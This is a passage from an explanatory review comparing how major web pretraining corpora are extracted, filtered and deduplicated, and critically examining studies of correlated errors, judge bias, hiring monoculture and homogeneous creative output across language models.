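| FineWeb-Edu | Part of FineWeb; 1.3 trillion tokens | trafilatura | As FineWeb | Score for educational value | Within each snapshot |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion tokens | resiliparse | Language filter and rules | Likeness to instruction data and Reddit explanations | Within each of 10 batches |
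| Dolma 3 | 104 snapshots, to December 2024; 4.5 trillion tokens in the training mix | resiliparse | DCLM's rules with small changes; English score above 0.65 | DCLM's examples plus chat data | Exact copies everywhere; near copies within each of 32 batches |
| Nemotron-CC | 99 snapshots, 2013 to 2024; 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them machine-written | jusText | English score threshold of 0.3; rules for lower-rated pages only | Highest score from three classifiers | Across all snapshots |

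### What each choice changes

The choice of snapshots limits what a corpus can contain. C4 comes entirely from the April 2019 snapshot, so it cannot include a correction that the canal's historian made in 2020. A corpus that spans many years, such as the one in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), can contain both the original page and the corrected one.

Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran DCLM's pipeline on the output of three extraction programs, trafilatura, resiliparse and jusText, and found that most surviving pages came through with only one of them. The pipeline could have inflated this difference by keeping different copies of near-identical pages in different runs. But most of the difference was real, because when the researchers pooled the three results and removed duplicates again, they lost only 7 to 8 per cent of the tokens.

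The programs also differ in which parts of a page they keep. JusText generally deletes tables, so if the canal's opening date appeared only in a table of waterways, Nemotron-CC would probably lack it, while DCLM might have it.

How much of each extractor's text remains after filtering depends on the filter. Su and colleagues chose jusText because it gave them 28.6 per cent more highly rated text than trafilatura did, as scored by FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Li and colleagues, who filtered with DCLM's classifier, got less text from jusText than from either of the other two extractors.

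A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in English. Graf and colleagues give Dolma 3's threshold as 0.65, while Nemotron-CC's is 0.3. A page that mixes English and Welsh might score 0.5, in which case only Nemotron-CC would keep it.

Rule-based filters remove pages with simple signs of poor quality, such as too many symbols or too few words, but they can also remove good text. C4's punctuation rule suits English prose but discards many lines in languages with other conventions. Su and colleagues found that a standard set of rules removed 18 per cent of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying the rules to such pages.

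Learned quality classifiers are much stricter. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which both use one, each leave out around 90 per cent of the data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is a smaller model trained to imitate the ratings that the language model Llama 3 gave a sample of web pages for educational value. DCLM's classifier learned to tell ordinary web pages from two kinds of approved text: sample exchanges for training assistants, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

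How developers handle duplicates determines how often a model trains on the same page. Su and colleagues report that near-duplicates make up roughly 80 per cent of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The likely reason, according to *Zyda-2* (2024), is that FineWeb-Edu's developers looked for duplicates only within each snapshot, and DCLM's only within each of ten batches. A page that the crawler fetched unchanged for 40 snapshots could therefore appear 40 times in FineWeb-Edu. C4, which comes from one snapshot, has far fewer near-duplicates, at 3 per cent according to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that removing both exact and near copies from RefinedWeb eliminated about half of the material.

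Dolma 3's developers kept the most recent copy from each group of near-identical pages. If a historian corrected a date on a web page from 1832 to 1836 and changed nothing else, and both versions fell in the same batch, Dolma 3 would contain only the corrected page. FineWeb-Edu could contain the wrong date once for every snapshot taken before the correction.

After filtering, a developer can also change the proportions of the pages that remain. Dolma 3's developers sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The resulting mixture has a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the archive does. They also repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times.

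### How many pages corpora share

The clearest count of overlap in English data comes from Su and colleagues, who ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on a single snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier selected, both selected only 10.1 per cent, FineWeb-Edu alone selected 35.4 per cent, and DCLM alone selected 54.4 per cent. Because the snapshot was the same, the difference comes from the classifiers.

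Even so, the classifiers agreed more often than chance would predict. The counts imply that DCLM's classifier picked about 22 per cent of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's picked. In a larger test on 13 snapshots, DCLM's classifier rated 11 per cent of all text as high quality, so if the two classifiers were unrelated, it should have picked only about 11 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's documents. The comparison is loose because one figure is a share of documents and the other a share of tokens.

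The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM selections overlap more in websites than in pages. Of the 1,000 domains that supplied the most documents to each, 368 were common to both. Both classifiers selected many pages from WordPress blogs and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Britannica ranked high only in FineWeb-Edu's selection, and the film database IMDb only in DCLM's.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and searched for near-duplicates across them. Removing duplicates shrank the combined Arabic text by 41 per cent, from 300.9 to 177.8 billion tokens. But most of the distinct text that remained in each language came from only one corpus. The share found in two or more was 30 per cent for Arabic, 33 per cent for Turkish and 36 per cent for Hindi.

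Some of that overlap exists because some corpora include others, as CulturaX includes the multilingual edition of C4. This helps explain why *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, finds that 58 per cent of C4's Tamil text has a near-duplicate in CulturaX but only 7 per cent of CulturaX's has one in C4. If the shared text is about the same size in both, CulturaX has roughly eight times as much Tamil as C4 (58/7). A single overlap percentage can therefore mislead when one corpus is much larger than the other.

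More specialised collections overlap much less. About nine in ten documents in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages and PDFs, have no match in the general German corpora that its makers checked. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, reports that less than 2 per cent of pages overlap with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains.

### Telling corpora apart

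Mansour and Heckel tested whether a program could identify which corpus a passage came from. They trained a small language model with 160 million parameters as a classifier, using 160 million tokens from each corpus, and tested it on 8,192 new passages per corpus.

The classifier identified the source corpus correctly 74.8 per cent of the time among C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. These three corpora went through broadly similar filters, none of them a learned quality filter. Accuracy rose to 94.1 per cent with C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. With five corpora, accuracy was 60.7 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing.

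People are far worse than the classifier at telling the two corpora apart. Mansour and Heckel asked two machine learning researchers to study passages from C4 and FineWeb and then identify the source of 50 new ones from each. The researchers averaged 63 per cent accuracy, against 88 per cent for the classifier and 50 per cent for guessing. Two people are a small sample, and they had seen far fewer passages than the classifier, but the gap is large.

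Much of what the classifier detects is formatting. In DCLM, for example, Resiliparse often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes the corpus easy to recognise. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 72.4 per cent. A simpler method that counted words and ignored their order reached 63.5 per cent, so the vocabulary differs too.

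Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini reword both corpora while keeping their content, and a classifier trained on the rewritten text still told them apart with 79.5 per cent accuracy. When the instructions also discouraged unnecessary formatting, accuracy dropped to 66 per cent. The remaining differences may partly reflect subject matter. In a sample from each corpus, FineWeb-Edu had many passages on science and education, and the corpora with learned filtering had much less advertising than C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb.

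These differences carry over into the text that models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a different corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu), and had each generate 8,192 passages from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2 per cent of the generated passages to the right corpus, compared with 89.8 per cent of real passages. The models also differed in size and in amount of training, but the classifier was not trained on any model's output, so it must have been recognising features of the corpora.

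Researchers can use the same method to roughly estimate the proportions of an undisclosed training mix if they have samples of the likely sources. Mansour and Heckel tried it on a model trained on a known mix of seven sources, and most of the estimates were close. However, the classifier mistook some general Common Crawl text for C4, which comes from the same archive.

### Why different corpora can have the same facts and gaps

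A classifier's accuracy does not measure how much information two corpora share. Suppose two developers extract text from the same pages, and one developer's program adds a blank line after every sentence. A classifier could tell the two corpora apart almost perfectly, even though they contain the same facts.

Filters choose among the pages in the archive and change their proportions. If a kind of page makes up a share p of the archive, and a pipeline is w times as likely to keep such a page as any other, the share of that kind in the corpus will be

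wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent and w at 5, the share rises to 4.8 per cent. If p is zero, as for a dialect the crawler never found, the share is zero whatever w is.

Filtering is less likely to remove a fact than a page, because many facts appear on more than one page. Suppose two strict filters each keep any given page with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of each other and of the other pages. The more pages state a fact, the more likely each filtered corpus is to contain it.

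| Pages that state the fact | One corpus contains it | Both corpora contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 17% |
| 20 | 88% | 77% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99% |

Several hundred sites repeat the canal's wrong date, so it would almost certainly enter both corpora, even if they shared hardly any pages. A fact on a single page would have only a 1 per cent chance of entering both if the filters were independent. Real filters are not, and the agreement that Su and colleagues measured would raise that chance to nearly 2 per cent. Pages that repeat a fact may also resemble one another, so a filter that targets travel advertising could remove many of them together.

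The same reasoning applies to falsehoods, and Graf and colleagues' simulations indicate that some planted comments would survive the filters.

Developers can fill gaps in the archive with text from elsewhere. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76 per cent of the tokens in Dolma 3's training mix. Another 14 per cent comes from academic PDFs that the Allen Institute gathered with its own crawler.

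Rewriting is a less reliable remedy. NVIDIA used a language model to rephrase Common Crawl pages for Nemotron-CC, producing 1.9 trillion tokens. The model was instructed to preserve the facts, so it should not have added any, but Su and colleagues did not check the rewritten text for accuracy. Any added facts would have come from the model's own training.

### Whether quality filters favour the same kind of page

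FineWeb-Edu and DCLM overlap little, but developers may still be choosing different pages of the same kind. One reason to suspect this is that several classifiers share training data. Dolma 3's classifier was trained on the same examples of good text as DCLM's, with chat data added. Nemotron-CC uses DCLM's classifier and two that NVIDIA trained on the same 460,000 sample pages as FineWeb-Edu's, but with ratings from different language models.

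Developers also tend to judge filters the same way, by training models on the filtered text and comparing the models' scores on public tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, compares four quality classifiers. Those that help models learn more from a given amount of data also tend to give higher ratings to text from the tests. Developers who choose the filter that scores best could therefore all end up selecting more pages that resemble exam questions.

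Filters may respond to style as much as substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its score from an "educational" classifier enough for it to pass the filter. A plain forum post that dates a canal correctly might be removed, while a polished article that gets the date wrong is kept.

Classifiers can share a weakness too. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that DCLM's classifier probably favours prose over computer code, and that openly available classifiers commonly miss code. Two corpora could therefore both contain too little code even if they shared no pages. Developers can easily fix this by adding code from GitHub, as the Allen Institute did for Dolma 3. There is no comparable source for most of the dialects and local subjects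 that a classifier might also rate poorly.

Some evidence also points against strong convergence. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, describes FineWeb-Edu as mainly educational and DCLM as more varied and conversational. Models trained on each did better on different tests, and the developers mixed the two. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that much of the benefit of quality classifiers comes from removing bad pages, and that they do not improve models by bringing a corpus closer to the text chosen as examples of quality. If so, filtered corpora may be alike mainly in the bad pages they exclude.

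The classifiers seem to favour similar kinds of page, with less advertising and more explanation, but the resulting corpora can still differ a lot. Strict filters can exclude many of the same pages even if they don't favour the same kind. If one filter keeps 8 per cent of the archive and another independently keeps 11 per cent, about 82 per cent of the archive (0.92 × 0.89) will be missing from both corpora. A looser corpus, such as FineWeb or the whole of Nemotron-CC, is more likely to include some of those pages.

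Alrashed and Orabona propose making corpora more alike on purpose. They treat a document's presence in several corpora as a sign of quality and keep only text found in at least two. In Arabic, a model trained on this text scored 4.5 per cent higher than one trained on the best single corpus. The method adds little work for developers who combine corpora, because they already search for duplicates, but it discards between 64 and 70 per cent of the distinct text in the three languages.

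## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

When language models from different companies get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than random guessing would predict. Shared web text could explain some of this, because differently filtered corpora probably still contain many of the same errors. But models also tend to choose wrong answers that look right, whatever text they learned from, and the main studies of correlated errors do not record what the models were trained on.

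### How often models agree when both are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. The first, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second, Stanford's HELM, includes closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

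Kim and colleagues excluded agreement on correct answers by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They counted how often the two models picked the same wrong option. On Hugging Face, the average pair did this 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. On HELM, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

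A few pairs of models agreed almost perfectly. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22 per cent of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. Shared web text alone could hardly produce such close agreement, so an undisclosed connection or a mistake in the leaderboard's records seems more likely.

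### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then ran regressions to find which kinds of model pairs agree most. The first row of the table gives the expected agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures). The next three rows show how much that figure changes for other kinds of pairs. For the résumés, agreement is the correlation between two models' differences from the human ratings, and a model is accurate if its ratings track the human ones.

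| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not included | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

On HELM, how often two models make the same mistakes depends much more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Two models from rival companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, choose the same wrong answer about 74 per cent of the time when both are wrong.

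None of these regressions included training data as a variable, so they cannot show whether a shared archive leads models to make the same mistakes. Architecture is a poor substitute for training data. Many of the models on Hugging Face were made by individuals who further trained somebody else's base model. Two versions of one base model share an architecture, a pretraining corpus and the starting values of their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The 7.6 points could come from any of these.

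The effect of accuracy on shared mistakes is just as hard to interpret. More accurate models may have trained on more text, and so share more of it. But they also get fewer questions wrong, and those are probably the questions with the most plausible wrong answers. Kim and colleagues drew their Hugging Face sample from the leaderboard's 500 most accurate models, which makes the effect harder to judge.

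A regression testing the archive's role would need some models trained without Common Crawl. Baack's review suggests such models would be hard to find among those whose developers describe their data.

### A similarity score

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that uses all the questions, including those that the models answer correctly. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares the observed agreement between two models, A, with the agreement expected of independent models that are equally accurate, E:

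(A − E) / (1 − E)

A model gives each option a probability. To find A, Goel and colleagues calculate the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities, then average this over the questions. For E, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let every question have k options. Then

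E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and always give one option their full probability, their accuracy alone would lead them to give the same answer about 65 per cent of the time (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they actually give the same answer 76 per cent of the time, their CAPA score is about 0.31. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement because both models are wrong.

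Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the result does not depend on how Kim and colleagues measured agreement. However, both measures assume that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any wrong option.

### When models grade each other

Shared mistakes matter in practice because developers use models to grade other models. For example, a judge that gets 20 per cent of a test's questions wrong might use its own answers as the key. It grades a weaker model that gets 40 per cent wrong, including 15 per cent that the judge also gets wrong. The judge wrongly marks the model down on the 5 per cent of questions that only the judge gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, the judge also gives credit for wrong answers on 9 per cent of the test. The model therefore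 scores 64 per cent (60 − 5 + 9) instead of 60. If they chose the same wrong option on only a third of those questions, as they would by guessing among three wrong options, the judge's two kinds of mistake would cancel out.

Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

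A judge from a different company is only a partial remedy. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without the answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

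### When models screen applicants

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate the hiring markets that the theory of monoculture describes. In one simulation, up to 20 firms use the same job description, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that it ranks highest. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model's ranking, the figure would be 75 per cent, because every firm would interview the same people.

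Using different models therefore prevents most of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Not all of the remaining 20 per cent is harmful, because some résumés are a poor fit for the job and competent human recruiters would reject many of them too.

The researchers also simulated markets in which each firm fills one job and applicants have their own preferences among firms. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, when all the firms shared a model, applicants who found work got jobs higher on their lists, but the firms hired fewer of the best applicants. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when the firms shared a model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms ranked applicants at random, because each application then had an independent chance of success.

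The firms did best when they used the newest model from each of several companies. These models resembled one another more than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Allowing for hard questions

An exam question about a canal might offer the correct year, 1836, and three wrong ones: 1832, 1736 and 1936. Models that get it wrong will probably choose 1832, the closest to the correct year. If each model that errs chooses 1832 75 per cent of the time and each of the other wrong years 12.5 per cent of the time, two independent models that both err will give the same answer 59 per cent of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), which is almost exactly the average rate on HELM.

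Differences in difficulty between questions can also make independent models look dependent. Suppose two independent models each answer 95 per cent of the easy half of a test correctly and 45 per cent of the hard half. Their overall accuracy is 70 per cent, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be right or both wrong on 58 per cent of the questions. The true figure is 70.5 per cent, because both usually succeed on the easy half. The error consistency score would be 0.30, although the models share no source of error.

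Jo and colleagues allow for difficulty with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing human tests. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ. Each item i on the test has a difficulty dᵢ and a discrimination aᵢ, which determines how much ability matters for that item. The probability that the model gets the item right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Confusingly, a higher value of d makes an item easier. The null model assumes that, once these values are fixed, the models answer independently.

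The researchers estimate ability and difficulty from the models' answers, subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and correlate the differences between models. A positive correlation means the models agree more than ability and difficulty would predict.

They tried this on the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used. When they gave every item the same difficulty, the models' remaining errors were strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank greatly on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. When they also gave each model several kinds of ability instead of one, the correlations moved further towards zero.

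The models may not be independent even if item difficulty explains most of their agreement. Jo and colleagues treat each answer option as a separate item, so a model is marked right on the wrong answer "1832" if it doesn't choose it. If hundreds of web pages give 1832 and nearly every model repeats it, their method will classify "1832" as a very hard item and leave little agreement unexplained. It would do the same if 1832 were merely an easy mistake to make. Allowing for difficulty can therefore remove the effect of an error widely copied on the web.

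### How similar models can hide monoculture

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing which models they analysed. When they included only OpenAI's models on HELM, which probably have much in common, they found almost no correlation between them after allowing for difficulty. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated with one another.

A question's difficulty can only be defined relative to the models that take the test. If every model in a group fails a question because of the same gap in their training, the method treats the question as hard. The failure looks like a shared weakness only when other models answer the question easily.

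The researchers found the same thing with simpler programs, whose similarity they could control. They trained 40 random forests, a common type of prediction program, to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forests seemed independent when analysed alone, but their similarity emerged when they were analysed with 17 programs of two other types and then also with 25 artificial ones that made mistakes at random.

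Jo and colleagues reach different conclusions about the two leaderboards. On HELM, the models differ mainly in overall ability. This could mean that they are independent, or that they are all alike and the data include no different model to reveal it. On Hugging Face, Jo and colleagues find some monoculture. The models there form two clusters, which seem to reflect who made the models and how, rather than strengths in particular subjects.

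Those clusters are evidence that related models make similar mistakes, but they provide little evidence about Common Crawl, which many unrelated developers use. If an archive affected every model on a leaderboard, it would make certain questions hard for all of them, and the method would attribute their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. Detecting the archive's influence would require a leaderboard with enough models trained on other text.

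### Forecasts compared with the same outcomes

Two studies in 2026 drew a more direct link to shared web data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.7 has an error of −0.3 if the answer was yes and +0.7 if it was no.

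The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the models behave like one oracle with some noise, and lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not try to separate their effects.

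However, most of the correlation could come from the way the paper defines an error. Every model's error on a question contains the same outcome, so the errors will correlate even if the forecasts don't. Suppose that half the events happen and that three models know nothing. Each forecasts 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise a variance of 0.01, so the correlation between any two models' errors is

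0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

which is higher than anything that Spiro measured.

Real models' forecasts contain some information about the outcomes, which reduces the correlation. Suppose instead that the models forecast 0.65 on average for events that happen and 0.35 for events that don't, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.19. The errors then correlate at 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.0361), or 0.77, which matches the paper's average. The mean squared error of these hypothetical forecasts is 0.16, about the same as Claude's and slightly better than the other two models'. Models as accurate as the real ones could therefore produce the reported correlation simply because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes.

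Even ideal forecasters would fail this test of independence. Everyone who understands a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, so their errors correlate perfectly even though nobody has made a mistake.

Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from an earlier study. A fairer test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, to remove the effect of the shared outcome. It would also apply the same calculation to people who answered the same questions.

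With a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, whatever the cause of the correlation.

Spiro gives another reason to suspect the training data. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the models tended to be too ready to forecast "yes" on the same subjects as Metaculus users, with a correlation of 0.87. The paper infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. But the correlation rests on five subjects, one of them with only 16 questions from that period, and people and models are again compared with many of the same outcomes. If unusually few of those 16 events happened, both would seem too ready to forecast "yes" on that subject.

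The résumé results have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from the scores of both models in a pair. If the human rater's errors were as large as the models' and all the errors were independent, the differences would still correlate at 0.5, so the reported 0.65 is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it appears. The leaderboard results do not have this problem because they record which wrong option each model chose.

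### Shared errors about writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left, whether it began as pictures, and whether people use it for religion. The models agreed with the answer key between 74.5 and 81.5 per cent of the time. All four contradicted the key on 172 of the 3,000 items.

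In 137 of those cases, the models gave a script a feature that, according to the key, it lacks. For example, they called the Thaana script of the Maldives religious and said that the Bamum script of Cameroon had begun as pictures. Fukui argues that the models learned these stereotypes from a common body of text, much of it written by outsiders, since four companies would not have separately built the same prejudices into their models.

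If the four models erred independently on each of the ten questions, at the rates Fukui reports, they would all be wrong on about 20 items. The actual number is more than eight times as high, so the models contradict the answer key together more often than their accuracy predicts. The fact that they give the same wrong answer adds no further evidence, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

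Some of the excess may come from the answer key. It lists the Arabic script as not using diacritics, but Arabic marks short vowels with signs above and below the letters, and all four models answered that it does use them. Religion accounts for 75 of the 172 cases. Fukui describes Thaana, Mongolian and Manchu as not *primarily* religious, but a model asked whether a script is used for religion could reasonably say yes to all three. The paper acknowledges that another expert might code some of these scripts differently. If 5 per cent of the key were wrong and the models knew the right answers, there would be 150 unanimous "errors".

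As a check, Fukui removed the religion question. That left 97 unanimous errors, when about four would be expected if the models erred independently. Many of the 97 concern diacritics, the direction of writing and whether a script began as pictures, so doubts about the answer key remain.

The paper's headline correlations, which range from 0.85 to 0.98, are weaker evidence. They compare how far each model's error rates on the ten questions differ from those expected of a guesser that says yes at the rate yes appears in the answer key. The same expected rates are used for all four models. If 80 per cent of scripts have one feature and 10 per cent have another, the guesser would wrongly attribute the first to 80 per cent of the scripts that lack it, and the second to 10 per cent. Models that wrongly attribute every feature about 10 per cent of the time would all be about 70 points below the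 guesser on the first feature and level with it on the second, so they would seem to share a distinctive bias. Fukui notes that the models' raw error rates resemble one another less.

Attributing the errors to shared text would require a null model that predicts how often four equally capable models would fail together if they had learned from different text. It would have to account for mistakes in the answer key, scripts that are obscure to everyone, and reasonable guesses. For example, a person who had never heard of Thaana might also guess that it had been used for religion. Independent experts could correct the key, but estimating the other two effects would require models that had not learned from the shared text.

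Even a convincing result of this kind would not single out Common Crawl, since Fukui blames the written record as a whole.

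## Similarity in style and default ideas

Most of the questions in those studies had a right answer, but many of the requests people send to chatbots do not. Thousands of answers would suit a request for a slogan or a metaphor, so accuracy alone would not lead two models to the same one. Models from different companies still often offer the same few ideas, although their wording differs enough that a program can usually identify which model wrote an answer.

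### A hundred open-ended requests

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to GPT-4. They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each 50 times. A model picks each token partly at random, so its 50 answers to a request could all have been different.

The researchers measured similarity with sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, a and b:

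cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The embedding reflects a text's topic, vocabulary and format as well as its ideas, so a high score can have several causes.

For about 79 per cent of the requests, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some models also used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

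The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

### Many rivers and few weavers

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, collecting 750 answers. They also obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. They then used Claude Fable 5, a language model, to record what each answer compared time to.

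Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the new answers and 90.2 per cent of the original ones. Weavers appeared in only 13.6 and 3.3 per cent. They were not even the second most common choice in either set: sculptors and pickpockets beat them in the new answers, and thieves in the original ones. (The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several metaphors.)

The two clusters were largely an artefact of plotting the answers in two dimensions. A two-dimensional plot of the new answers keeps at most 41 per cent of the variation in their embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to fuller embeddings of the original answers, they got four groups with one method, five with another and more than 40 with the third.

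This correction does not make the models look more original. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, so two chosen at random would both use it about 72 per cent of the time (0.851²). With an even split between rivers and weavers, two random answers would share a metaphor only half the time. Rivers appeared in 604 new answers. Each model gave 50 answers, so these must have come from at least 13 of the 15 models, and therefore from all three companies.

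However, answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, food and the internet. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers on average, excluding the fifth or so that the labelling model could not classify.

### How much similarity to expect

Answers to unrelated requests are a weak null model, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having Claude label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings.

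The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of repetition. Two answers can therefore count as repetitive even if their ideas have nothing in common.

An average similarity score does not show how many answers share the same idea. Suppose that two answers have a similarity of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they do not. If 80 per cent of the answers share one idea and each of the rest has its own, the average is about 0.80 (0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70). The average could be the same if every answer loosely reworded one idea.

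Some repetition remains after this adjustment. In one of the original experiments, 61.2 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself. The evidence from embeddings is weaker for different models. Their average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is about the level of answers with different ideas. Counting the answers that mention rivers is a more direct test.

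Jiang and colleagues offer one other measure of similarity between models. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and found that these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 independent writers answering the same request.

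Models that share a default idea can still know others. Sculptors, trains and candles all appeared as metaphors for time without any special instruction. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery, or told the models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers were too unusual to classify.

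### How much people agree

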